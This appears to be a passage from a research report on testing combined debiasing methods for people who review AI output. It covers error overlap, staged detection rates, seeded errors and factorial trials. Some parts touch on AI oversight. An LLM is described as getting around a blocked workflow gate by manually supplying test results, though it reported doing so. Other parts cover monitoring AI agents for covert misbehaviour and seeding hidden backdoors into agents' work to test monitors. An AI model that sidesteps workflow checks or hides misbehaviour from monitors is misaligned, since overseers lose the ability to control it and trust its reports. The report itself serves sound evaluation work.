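Jarmak also suggests varying the extra work with the reviewer's state of mind, based on a study of 20 programmers by Barke and colleagues (2023). When programmers thought they already knew the plan, they used AI suggestions to go faster and checked them lightly. When they were still looking for an approach, they compared and rejected suggestions more actively. An extra check might therefore help most when reviewers think they already know the plan. But the programmers in the study handled short suggestions, and a person reviewing a large change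 may switch between states several times. Software would also have to guess the state from signs such as a very quick approval, which could equally come from an expert.

### What 22 developers suggested

Zhou and colleagues offer a wider choice of methods. Besides observing developers at work, they showed 22 other developers written scenarios of biased behaviour and asked what might help. They sorted the suggested practices by when a developer would use them, and separately listed techniques from fields such as psychology, management and healthcare.

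| Stage | Developers' suggestions | Techniques from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Before prompting | Clarify the requirements, study the existing design, break up the task, write tests first, try the problem without the LLM | Anticipate how the project could fail (a "pre-mortem"), have someone question early ideas, compare the plan with similar cases, divide the work, use bias checklists |
| Prompting | Give precise instructions, context and examples; ask the LLM to explain its suggestion and look for faults | Explain one's own reasoning to expose mistakes; let the LLM point out flaws and then refine the prompt |
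| Evaluating the response | Read the code line by line, add and test small pieces, compare alternatives, consult other sources, ask a colleague | Check claims against sources; monitor the AI system for new biases |
| After applying the suggestion | Rerun earlier tests, update the documentation, keep a way to undo the change | None listed |

These practices are suggestions. Nobody measured whether developers who follow them accept fewer faults, and the borrowed techniques come from research in other settings. Zhou and colleagues also matched each practice to the biases it might counter. They matched help from coworkers to all 15 bias categories, including two they never saw in their recordings, so the matches are a poor guide to which practice to choose.

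The stages are more useful for finding gaps. A team might discover that all its precautions come after the LLM has answered, when anchoring has already begun. Trying the problem without the LLM would fill that gap. The list doesn't show which practices conflict, though. For example, a developer who asks the LLM to explain its code before reading the code line by line will read it with the LLM's explanation in mind.

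Practices in the last stage mostly limit the damage from a bad decision. A team that can undo a change in a minute can tolerate more mistakes than one that can't. But some of the surveyed developers valued easy reversal because it lets people try riskier suggestions, which could offset part of the added safety.

### How many errors do two methods catch together?

Suppose reviewers miss 40 of every 100 wrong outputs. Used alone, method A catches half of those misses, or 20, and method B catches 40% of them, or 16. The number still missed when a team uses both is:

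errors still missed = 40 − 20 − 16 + errors that both methods catch

Everything therefore depends on the overlap. The table assumes 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and two minutes per output for method B.

| Overlap | Errors both catch | Errors still missed | Errors B adds to A | Minutes of B per added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B catch different errors | 0 | 4 | 16 | 125 |
| A and B are independent | 8 | 12 | 8 | 250 |
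| B catches only what A catches | 16 | 20 | 0 | No gain |

The combination can thus leave 4%, 12% or 20% of the errors, although each method performs as it did alone. Independence means that B catches 40% of the errors A misses and 40% of the errors A catches. Assuming independence is convenient but often overestimates how many errors the combination catches, because some errors are easier than others for almost any method to catch.

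For example, suppose 20 of the 40 missed errors are easy to catch and 20 are hard. A catches 16 easy ones and 4 hard ones, and B catches 14 easy ones and 2 hard ones, so the totals are still 20 and 16. Even if the methods are independent within each group, about 16 errors remain instead of 12. The real overlap can be even larger. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from GPT-4's review found far fewer of the planted faults than they would have if they had searched independently of it.

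The best method to combine with A may therefore be one that catches few misses alone. If method C catches only 10 of the 40 misses, but none that A catches, A and C together leave 10. A and an independent B leave 12, although B alone catches more than C.

Combining methods also increases false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 5% of the 900 correct outputs, A raises 45 false alarms for its 20 extra catches. Adding an independent B raises about 43 more for 8 extra catches, which is more than twice as many false alarms per catch. The team could instead flag an output only when both methods flag it. That would leave about two false alarms but catch only 8 of the 40 missed errors, fewer than either method alone.

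### Fatigue, later checks and fixed deadlines

The calculation assumes that people use each method as carefully in a combination as they would alone. Fatigue is one reason they may not. A handler who has written notes, followed links and answered objections has less attention left for the final question. Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers may learn to fill a required field with meaningless text. Fatigue affects the last step most, which is a problem for a design that places its strongest check at the moment of approval.

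People may also take less care because they know another check follows, though this is a plausible concern rather than a measured effect. A handler who expects a critic and a supervisor to look at the file might skim it, while the supervisor assumes that the handler read it closely. Suppose A therefore catches 30% of the missed errors instead of 50%, and B still independently catches 40% of what remains. Together they leave about 17% of all errors instead of 12%, which is still better than the 20% left by a careful A alone. But if B can catch only the errors that a careful A would catch, adding B can't help, and any loss of care makes the result worse.

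A fixed deadline can cancel the benefit more directly. Suppose a handler has 200 minutes for 20 summaries, or ten minutes each, and the organisation adds steps that take four minutes per summary. If the deadline stays the same, six minutes remain for the original reading. To keep the full ten, the handler needs either 280 minutes for all 20 summaries or a smaller load of 14.

Jarmak makes a similar point about adding a forcing step under an impossible deadline, and cites a pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues (2024) in which time pressure made automation-bias errors larger but not more frequent. The study is weak support, because the similar pattern in that group's 2026 experiment could easily be chance. But reviewers facing such a deadline have too little time regardless of what the study found.

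One response is to reserve the full process for selected cases. Jarmak recommends giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can do it. Fixed rules catch exact violations, such as a missing approval. One kind of AI judge assesses cases that need context, and another reviews sequences of actions for problems that no single document would reveal. People decide the cases that these checks refer to them. This ordering comes from one practitioner's account, and no study has measured its value.

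The evidence for selecting cases at all is somewhat better. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) on detecting covert misbehaviour by AI agents. Sending selected cases to people improved the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The gain might differ in ordinary review or at another false-alarm rate. Even at 1%, a million harmless actions would produce 10,000 false alarms. The approach also misses any error that the automated checks rate as safe.

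When a check passes a case on, someone must have the power to stop the work. Jarmak therefore recommends specifying who decides, which work pauses in the meantime, and what allows it to resume. Otherwise an AI agent may carry on with a change while the objection sits unread in a queue. The process also needs a way to bypass the check in an emergency, with a record of who bypassed it and why.

### A three-level review of large code changes

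A reviewer can't read every part of a code change spread over ten files with equal care. To address this problem, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, worked with JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, to develop a design that combines several methods. Seventeen practitioners described their difficulties in a workshop, and seven of them returned to sketch solutions. The researchers turned the sketches into a prototype with three levels.

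The reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, which can include diagrams and a guided explanation written by the LLM. The reviewer then goes through the files one at a time. The tool marks files and lines as riskier if developers have rarely changed them, and a separate AI "judge" gives red, yellow or green lights for possible bugs and security problems. Other safeguards limit what the coding agent can do on the reviewer's computer. Finally, the reviewer examines "chunks", the smallest groups of edits that must go in together for the program to compile and pass its tests. Each chunk appears next to the part of the prompt it belongs to.

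The parts address different problems. Risk marks direct the reviewer's limited attention, chunks make related edits easier to check together, and the link to the prompt helps the reviewer notice code that does something nobody requested. But chunks contain only the LLM's edits. If the LLM changes a price from cents to euros and doesn't update the invoicing module, no chunk will include that module. The reviewer would have to notice the connection in the overview diagram.

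The order also carries a risk, because a reviewer who begins with the LLM's guided explanation sees the author's account before forming a view, and the judge's green light may then discourage a closer look. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's verdicts are also LLM output and want the tool to present them as uncertain. A team could go further by showing the diagrams first and hiding the explanation and the lights until the reviewer has noted which files need attention.

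The evaluation can't show whether the design prevents errors. Forty-three practitioners watched an animated demonstration and answered a survey, but none reviewed a change with the prototype as part of the survey, and the researchers didn't count faults caught. Respondents rated the three levels between 3.50 and 3.91 on a five-point scale. 63% expected to make better decisions about merging changes, and 63% expected less effort than with their current tools. About a third had also taken part in the earlier workshops, which may have made them more favourable. The researchers discarded another 54 responses that they judged to be LLM-generated.

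Several respondents commented that they wanted to move freely between the levels, which a fixed sequence prevents. Free movement would suit experienced reviewers, who adapt their approach to each change, but it would also let them open the judge's verdict first.

### Eight phases and nineteen kinds of criticism

*IACDM* (Interactive Adversarial Convergence Development Methodology; Moreira, 2026) combines methods across a whole software project instead of a single review. One person directs an LLM through eight phases: understanding the problem, designing the program, criticising the design, simplifying it, deciding whether it is stable, writing the code, testing it, and reviewing the lessons. The project can move to the next phase only when it meets set conditions.

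The process uses several familiar methods. In the first phase, the LLM explains the problem back to the person, who judges whether the explanation matches what they meant. This gives the person something specific to correct, whereas an LLM asked whether it has understood will probably say yes. But this check can't reveal a misunderstanding that the person shares, and a fluent explanation may sound right when it's wrong. Moreira acknowledges both limits.

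In the criticism phase, the LLM criticizes the design from up to 19 angles, which Moreira calls lenses. Seven of them, including security and hidden assumptions, apply to every project. The others, such as the effect of automated decisions on people, apply when relevant. The person then decides which objections to resolve. Criticism and simplification repeat until no critical objections remain and less than 15% of the design's structure has changed since the last version. Moreira chose the 15% threshold by judgement, not from data.

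Moreira tested whether the lenses overlap. Across 12 projects, the LLM produced 1,100 findings, which it grouped into 1,029 distinct defects. Every lens found at least one defect that no other lens found, and on average only 11% of a lens's defects overlapped with those of other lenses. The overlap calculation requires this kind of measurement.

The figure is uncertain because the LLM that wrote the findings also decided which were duplicates. It marked 71 pairs as duplicates, while one outside evaluator marked 340. Merging every pair that any evaluator marked reduced the 1,029 defects to 668, although every lens still found some that no other lens did. The experiment also had no list of known faults to compare with the findings. If an LLM invents a different false objection under each lens, the lenses will appear not to overlap even though they add nothing useful.

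Enforcing a sequence also caused problems in the projects. A program outside the LLM was supposed to record that the tests had passed before work could continue, but in four of the 12 projects it failed to record this. Each time, the LLM got past the block by manually giving the program real test results, and reported doing so. People would probably also find a way around a check that blocks finished work. Each added check therefore needs testing for wrongly blocked work as well as for missed errors.

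In one project, the person approved the result without running the program, and four defects were found afterwards. A single project can't show how much difference running the program would have made.

Nobody has compared the full method with working without it. Moreira created the method, directed the 12 projects and assessed the results. Moreira also says that its effectiveness remains unknown. The overlap test supports using several kinds of criticism, but it doesn't show that a person who receives them approves fewer faults.

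### Combined remedies for LLM judges

Experiments on models can compare combinations more cheaply than experiments on people. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies, including an untreated baseline, for LLMs that choose the better of two answers. The main results cover five strategies and five models, run between April and June 2025.

In a position swap, the judge compares the same two answers twice, in opposite orders, and the result is a tie if the verdicts disagree. A second strategy has the judge score each answer on five criteria, and a third requires step-by-step reasoning. The combined strategy asks for both the scores and the reasoning in one prompt and runs it twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

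The first set of questions, MT-Bench, contains ordinary comparisons and uses people's preferences as the reference. The second, LLMBar, contains pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has attractive features that distract from this. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference.

| Judge | MT-Bench: baseline | Swap | Combined | LLMBar: baseline | Swap | Combined |
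|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combined strategy was the best of the five for three models. On LLMBar, it did worse than no remedy for three models, including Llama, which it had helped on MT-Bench. The abstract reports three improvements on MT-Bench that remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, while the discussion reports two. Both include the combined strategy's gains for Claude and Flash.

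The rule for ties explains much of the difference between the two tests. People called 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons a tie, so a tie was often a reasonable verdict. On LLMBar one answer was always better, so every tie was a mistake. The combined strategy made these mistakes too because it includes the position swap. Step-by-step reasoning alone never scored below the baseline on either test.

One part of a combination can also make another less harmful. With the position swap alone, 131 of Claude's 400 verdicts on MT-Bench were ties. The combined strategy reduced this to 50, because its fuller prompt made Claude more consistent when the answers were swapped. Even so, the combined gains on MT-Bench were close to the sum of the single gains from swapping, scoring and reasoning. Claude's single gains add up to 10.0 percentage points, and the combination gained 11.5. Flash's add up to 8.7,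 and the combination gained 7.5. Each score is uncertain by about five points either way, so these differences don't show whether the methods strengthened or weakened each other.

The combined strategy improved Claude's agreement with people the most, but it didn't reduce Claude's bias towards formatted answers, whereas step-by-step reasoning alone did. Soumik measured how much each judge preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted answer. Claude scored 0.68 with no remedy, 0.49 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.73 with the combined strategy.

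These results are evidence only about models, which don't take less care when they expect a second reading, as people might. The rule for disagreement still raises a useful question for human review, namely what should happen when a handler and a critic disagree. Sending the file to a third person has very different consequences from letting the payment go through by default.

### The nearest evidence from people

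Zhou and colleagues, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, Moreira, and Soumik report no experiment that gave human reviewers several debiasing methods together and compared the combination with each method alone. Jarmak cites no such experiment to support the advice on combining checks.

Some experiments on individual methods come close to testing a combination. Braz and colleagues added a checklist to a security instruction, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues added a required written reply to a warning. Neither addition brought a reliable improvement, but both experiments were so small that they could have missed a useful one. The second Pakistani trial found a benefit, but it tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light only together.

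Another way to combine methods is to divide them among several people, so that nobody has to do every step. Moreira describes an older technique, Perspective-Based Reading, in which each reviewer reads the same document as a user, a designer or a tester. In controlled experiments, teams of professional developers found more defects this way than with their usual technique. But a later study by Regnell and colleagues (2000) found that reviewers using different perspectives did not differ significantly in how many defects they found or which ones. The benefit may therefore have come from giving each reader a definite procedure rather than from varying the procedures. If so, an insurer that assigns three handlers to look for different problems might do just as well if all three followed the same good procedure.

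## How is a combination tested stage by stage?

An organisation that combines several methods has to test them together, because their separate results don't show how they will work combined. The simplest test counts how many errors get through before and after the organisation adopts the methods. That is the most important number, but if it doesn't improve, it doesn't show why. Measuring each stage of the review shows where errors get through, and comparing groups that use different methods shows which method made the difference.

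### From opening the file to fixing the error

To stop an error, a reviewer usually has to open the evidence, notice the problem, flag it and correct it properly. If the reviewer fails at any of these stages, the error stays in the output that people use.

| Stage | Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | Share of wrong outputs for which the reviewer opened the evidence that reveals the error | Log of the files, pages and links opened |
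| Noticed | Of the errors whose evidence the reviewer opened, the share they recognised | Private notes, or a question after the decision |
| Flagged | Of the errors noticed, the share the reviewer reported | Review system |
| Correctly fixed | Of the errors flagged, the share that are right in the final version | Comparison with the known right answer |
| Escaped | Share of all wrong outputs that are still wrong when someone uses them | Check of final versions, later repairs and complaints |

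In the insurance file, one handler might notice the €4,800 but flag nothing, and that handler needs a reason to speak up. Another might flag the €8,400 but change it to €7,000, which is also wrong, and needs a better way to correct amounts.

Some stages are easy to record. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking which sources people click on, measuring how much they change a draft, and following up when the consequences take days or weeks to appear. Noticing a problem is harder to measure because it leaves no record. It is better to ask reviewers "Did anything look wrong?" after the decision, for a random sample of files, because asking before every decision would itself prompt them to check. It is also better to have them point to the problem, since people can sincerely remember checks they never made.

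A study's conclusion can depend on which stage of the review it measures. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. The experts expressed clear disagreement with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, so they could partly tell the two apart. But they revised 21% of the ratings on planted errors and 17% of those on correct assessments. The revisions alone would have suggested that the experts could hardly tell the difference.

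Delays between stages matter too, because an AI agent's mistake can do harm before anyone fixes it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring three intervals for problems in the work of AI agents: from the agent's action to an automatic flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. If the second interval is the longest, adding reviewers will help more than a faster monitor.

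### When a gain at one stage disappears

Because each rate applies only to the errors that reach that stage, the share of errors fixed is the product of the four rates:

opened × noticed × flagged × correctly fixed = 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.39

In this invented example, reviewers fix 39% of the errors. Of every 100 errors, 10 remain because the reviewer doesn't open the evidence, 36 because the reviewer opens it but doesn't notice the problem, about 11 because the reviewer notices the problem but says nothing, and about 4 because the correction is wrong. Noticing is therefore the obvious stage to improve.

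Suppose the organisation adds a checklist that raises the noticing rate from 0.60 to 0.75. If the other rates stay the same, reviewers fix 49% of the errors. But if the extra work makes them less willing to report problems and the flagging rate falls to 0.65, the share fixed drops back to 39%. A test that measured only noticing would show a gain of 15 percentage points, even though reviewers fix no more errors than before. Something similar may have happened in the emissions experiment, where people flagged fewer figures when they had to type a correction.

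The flagging rate can fall even if reviewers are as careful as before, because the checklist might help them notice subtle problems that they are less sure about. If they still flag 80% of the errors they would have noticed anyway, but only half of the additional ones, the overall flagging rate falls to 74%, while the share of errors fixed still rises, to 45%. Whether the checklist helped depends on the share of errors fixed, and the rates at each stage help explain that result.

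*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses a chain of this kind to simulate checks on American food benefits. AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among its flags. When reviewers check only AI-flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target if either rate is lowered to 60%, and 21 do if either is raised to 100%. The results are the same for either stage because the two rates are multiplied.

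In the simulation, even perfect detection doesn't help with the kinds of error that the AI can't detect. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, brings 24 or 25 jurisdictions to the target at the lower rates and 27 at the higher ones. These results come from assumptions rather than observations of reviewers, but they show why adding a second way to find the errors a weak stage misses can help more than perfecting that stage.

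Jarmak reports the same problem in AI coding systems, where improvements at one layer often fail to improve the final result.

### Seeded errors

Measuring these rates requires knowing where the errors are, which nobody does in ordinary work. Real errors may also be too rare to measure these rates reliably. In an example by Jarmak, 2% of outputs have a defect, so a sample of 100 contains only two, and missing one changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points.

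Seeded errors, which are known faults placed in the material on purpose, solve both problems because the organisation can follow each one through the stages. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes seeding flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, across all the work of a company's AI agents. This would measure the share of seeded flaws that both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers miss. According to the paper, nobody has yet published a comparable test of the people who work downstream of such monitors.

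*Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information to check that human reviewers meaningfully influence decisions. It also recommends logging when reviewers challenge or override an automated decision and what they considered.

Seeded errors can help estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch 60% of the seeded errors and also find 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which they missed 20. This works only if seeded and real errors are equally hard to catch. If those 30 were just 30% of the real errors, there were 100, and reviewers missed 70.

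Seeded errors may well be easier to catch than real ones, because obvious mistakes are the simplest to invent. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of the seeded errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. By choosing larger errors, a team could nearly double its apparent detection rate without improving the review.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial AI review tools. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The reviewers weren't people, but the result is a good reason to include missing facts in a seeded test as well as wrong ones. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and nobody knows how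 closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

A better set uses real errors that reviewers missed earlier, which the team can plant in new files. The results should also be weighted by how common each kind of error is in actual work. If reviewers catch 80% of copying errors and 30% of omissions, a test with equal numbers of both gives a catch rate of 55%. If omissions make up 80% of the real errors and copying errors the rest, the catch rate in actual work is 40%. This correction is still incomplete because the team knows only about the errors that somebody eventually found. A careful second review of a random sample of approved outputs would reveal some of the rest.

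Frequent seeding can also change how people work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that checked briefs for one wrong figure. The model checked more when the researchers told it, truthfully, that errors were more common. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The experiment didn't test people, but they may also search less when errors are rare.

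Keeping the error rate realistic makes the test slow. Adding 10 seeded errors to 1,000 outputs that contain 20 real ones raises the error rate from 2% to 3%. At that rate of seeding, the team needs 10,000 outputs to collect 100 seeded errors, and a detection rate of 60% would still be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Planting errors among people's real work also raises ethical problems. Staff should know that the organisation plants errors, even if they don't know where or when. Every group in an experiment should get the same notice, since the notice may make people more alert. Managers should use the results to judge the process rather than punish individuals, or reviewers will start flagging everything that might be a trap. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the planted errors, and the system should restore the correct version before anyone can act on an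 error. Where even a short delay could hurt someone, as in urgent medical care, archived cases are safer.

### Adding or removing one method at a time

Suppose an insurer tests a warning and an answer-first rule on four groups of handlers and measures the share of wrong summaries they flag.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Summary's figure visible from the start | 60% | 70% |
| Handler answers first | 72% | 76% |

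An insurer that adds one method at a time sees only part of this table. If it starts with the warning, detection rises from 60% to 70%, and adding the answer-first rule then raises it to 76%, so the rule seems to add 6 points. If it starts with the rule, the rule seems to add 12 points and the warning only 4. Each method's apparent effect therefore depends on the order in which the insurer introduces them. Handlers may also improve with practice between the steps, which makes the later method look more effective than it is.

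One way to test a combination is to start with the complete process and remove one method at a time. Jarmak recommends doing this with the components of AI coding systems and rerunning the evaluation after each removal. Without the warning, detection falls from 76% to 72%, and without the answer-first rule it falls to 70%. This is the right test for an organisation that wants to know whether it can drop a step. It also requires few versions of the process. Six methods need only seven versions, the complete one and six that each lack one method.

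But removal can make useful methods look worthless. If two methods catch exactly the same errors, removing either one alone doesn't change which errors are caught. A team that then drops both loses their whole benefit, so teams have to test the remaining methods again after each removal.

### The factorial experiment

A factorial experiment tests every on/off combination, so it produces the whole table. The interaction is the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the single effects. Here the warning alone adds 10 points and the answer-first rule alone adds 12, so their sum predicts 82%. The actual result is 76%, which gives an interaction of −6 points:

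76 − 70 − 72 + 60 = −6

Some overlap between methods is normal, so a negative interaction doesn't prove that they interfere with each other. Two independent methods with these single effects would reach 79% together, which accounts for half of the −6 interaction. Fatigue or a larger overlap could account for the rest.

In the table, the warning adds 10 points on its own and 4 points when handlers already answer first, an average of 7. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, ask researchers to specify which of these three effects they want to estimate. An insurer that already has the answer-first rule should expect 4 points, even if a published trial reports the average of 7.

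A factorial experiment needs four groups to test two methods but 64 to test six, and testing many interactions makes it likely that some will look real by chance. It is usually better to test only the two or three methods with the best evidence.

The test procedure can also apply a debiasing method by accident. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential procedure, in which people typically answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. If an experiment on the answer-first rule measures every group this way, everyone answers first, so no group is untreated. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, who may respond differently from people who do the work every day.

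### How large does the experiment have to be?

Interactions are much harder to measure than average effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why with two formulas, where N is the total number of observations and σ is how much individual results vary:

standard error of the average effect = 2σ/√N

standard error of the interaction = 4σ/√N

The average effect compares one half of the sample with the other. The interaction is a difference between two differences, and each of its four averages comes from a quarter of the sample, so its standard error is twice as large. Halving the standard error takes four times as many observations, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times the sample, and detecting an interaction half that size takes about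 sixteen times.

*Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* includes a table of the sample sizes needed to detect an interaction. When the average effect is 0.3 standard deviations, a trial needs 10,624 people in total to detect an interaction of 0.15, 2,656 to detect one of 0.3, and 664 to detect one of 0.6.

Large interactions do occur. One method might work only when the other is absent, or might do harm when the other is present. But *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* warns that interactions are often modest, and that the sample needed depends on their shape. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. If it detects the interaction, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large.

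The insurer needs about 1,300 decisions on wrong summaries to have an 80% chance of detecting the warning's average effect of 7 points, and about 7,300 to have the same chance of detecting the interaction of −6. These figures hold only if the decisions are independent, but decisions by the same handler tend to be alike. If each handler judges ten wrong summaries and the correlation between those decisions is 0.1, detecting the interaction takes about 13,800 decisions, or 1,380 handlers, a test that few insurers could run.

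With 200 wrong summaries in each group, the estimated interaction would be −6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to 7. The insurer couldn't tell whether the methods strengthen or largely duplicate each other. A non-significant interaction in a small study is therefore no evidence that the effects simply add up.

Kahan and colleagues describe two good uses of a factorial trial: testing two methods with roughly the sample needed for one, and finding out whether they interact. One trial can't do both well, because detecting an interaction takes a larger sample, which removes the saving. Many trials designed to study interactions are too small to detect them. An organisation that only has to choose a process can run a simpler test of whether the combination beats the best single method by enough to justify the extra work. In the example, that difference is 4 points. Detecting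 it still takes about 3,800 decisions, but only two groups.

### Effects that change with practice

A method may work well in its first week and poorly in its tenth, once reviewers have learned to click past it. Reviewers may also learn a habit that remains after the method is removed. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that separate these possibilities. They study access to an algorithm's advice, but the same comparisons work for a debiasing method.

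The schedule below applies their design to six teams over three months. The detection rates are invented.

| Team | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Errors caught in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On | On | On | 66% |
| B | Off | Off | Off | 60% |
| C | Off | On | On | 68% |
| D | Off | Off | On | 72% |
| E | On | Off | Off | 61% |
| F | On | On | Off | 63% |

The global effect compares constant use with no use (A and B), a gain of 6 points. The immediate effect compares first use with no use (D and B), a gain of 12. The habituation effect compares constant use with first use (A and D), a loss of 6. The skilling effect compares teams that have just lost the method with those that never had it (F and B), a gain of 3. So the method has lost half its initial benefit by the third month, but reviewers seem to have learned something from it. A one-day experiment would have measured only the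 gain of 12.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 had examined such changes, even though every trial gave at least some people repeated exposure. The count may be slightly off because an AI tool did the search and the first extraction of data, which one researcher then corrected, but the neglect is still clear.

Many experiments switch the assistance on and off at random for each decision. This controls well for differences between people, but the effects of one case can carry over to the next. A handler who has answered first on five files may form an independent view of the sixth without being asked. The "off" cases then look better than they would if the handler had never used the method, so the method seems less useful than it is.

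A trial that provides the AI on a random half of the decisions can also underestimate the effect of habits that take time to form. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the AI more the longer they use it, and the model assumes that agreement rises equally for right and wrong advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time and long, constant use makes people accept 20 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong advice, accuracy rises by 16 points. A trial like this lets only half of the habit form, so it misses 8 of those points.

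### Introducing a method team by team

Reviewers who work together share tips and complaints, so a method given to one person can influence a colleague who doesn't have it. Randomising whole teams reduces this problem. In a stepped-wedge trial, every team starts without the method and switches to it at a randomly chosen time, which suits an organisation that can't train everyone at once. Wang and Baiocchi call their version a "double wedge" because some teams also lose the method at staggered times, which makes it possible to measure the skilling effect.

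The analysis should compare teams within the same month. If an LLM supplier updates the model in March, error rates may fall in every team, and a before-and-after comparison would make that drop look like an effect of the new review process. Using seeded errors of equal difficulty throughout helps separate the reviewers' performance from the model's.

The main drawback is the small number of teams. If handlers in a team behave alike, six teams of ten provide much less information than sixty independent people. Spreading the teams over six schedules leaves even fewer teams for each comparison. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, which used individuals rather than teams, the double wedge estimated the overall effect more accurately than randomising each decision only above about 175 people when past exposure had a strong influence, and above about 3,700 when it had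 a weak one. A smaller organisation that mainly wants the overall effect should randomly assign people or teams to use the method throughout or not at all.

In a field test of a combination, some teams also have to use each method alone. If every team gets the warning in spring and the answer-first rule in autumn, the trial can't separate the effect of the answer-first rule from the effect of practice with the warning.

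### What should the results include?

The detection rate alone can make a poor combination look good. The next table adds invented costs to the insurer's experiment. Some false alarms end when a colleague confirms that the summary is right, but others lead the insurer to reject or change a correct summary, so the table counts these separately.

| | Errors flagged | False alarms | Correct output rejected | Minutes per summary |
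|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 5% | 2% | 6.0 |
| Warning | 70% | 9% | 4% | 6.5 |
| Answer first | 72% | 6% | 2% | 10.0 |
| Both | 76% | 11% | 5% | 10.5 |

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 summaries are wrong. Adding the warning to the answer-first rule catches less than one more error, but it causes 49 more false alarms and 29 more rejections of correct summaries, and takes more than eight extra hours. Sensitivity (d′) is also lower with the two methods combined than with the rule alone. The insurer should probably leave the warning out, even though the combination catches the most errors.

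A useful account of such a test should therefore include:

- The share of errors that reviewers opened the evidence for, noticed, flagged and correctly fixed, and the share that escaped, for every group.
- False alarms and correct outputs rejected, with the number of correct outputs as the denominator.
- Time per output, including the time colleagues spend on false alarms, and the delay before a correction takes effect.
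- How the seeded errors compare with real ones in kind, difficulty and frequency.
- How long reviewers had used each method, and whether its effect changed.
- Which comparisons the researchers chose in advance, whether they expected an interaction, and its estimated size with a confidence interval.
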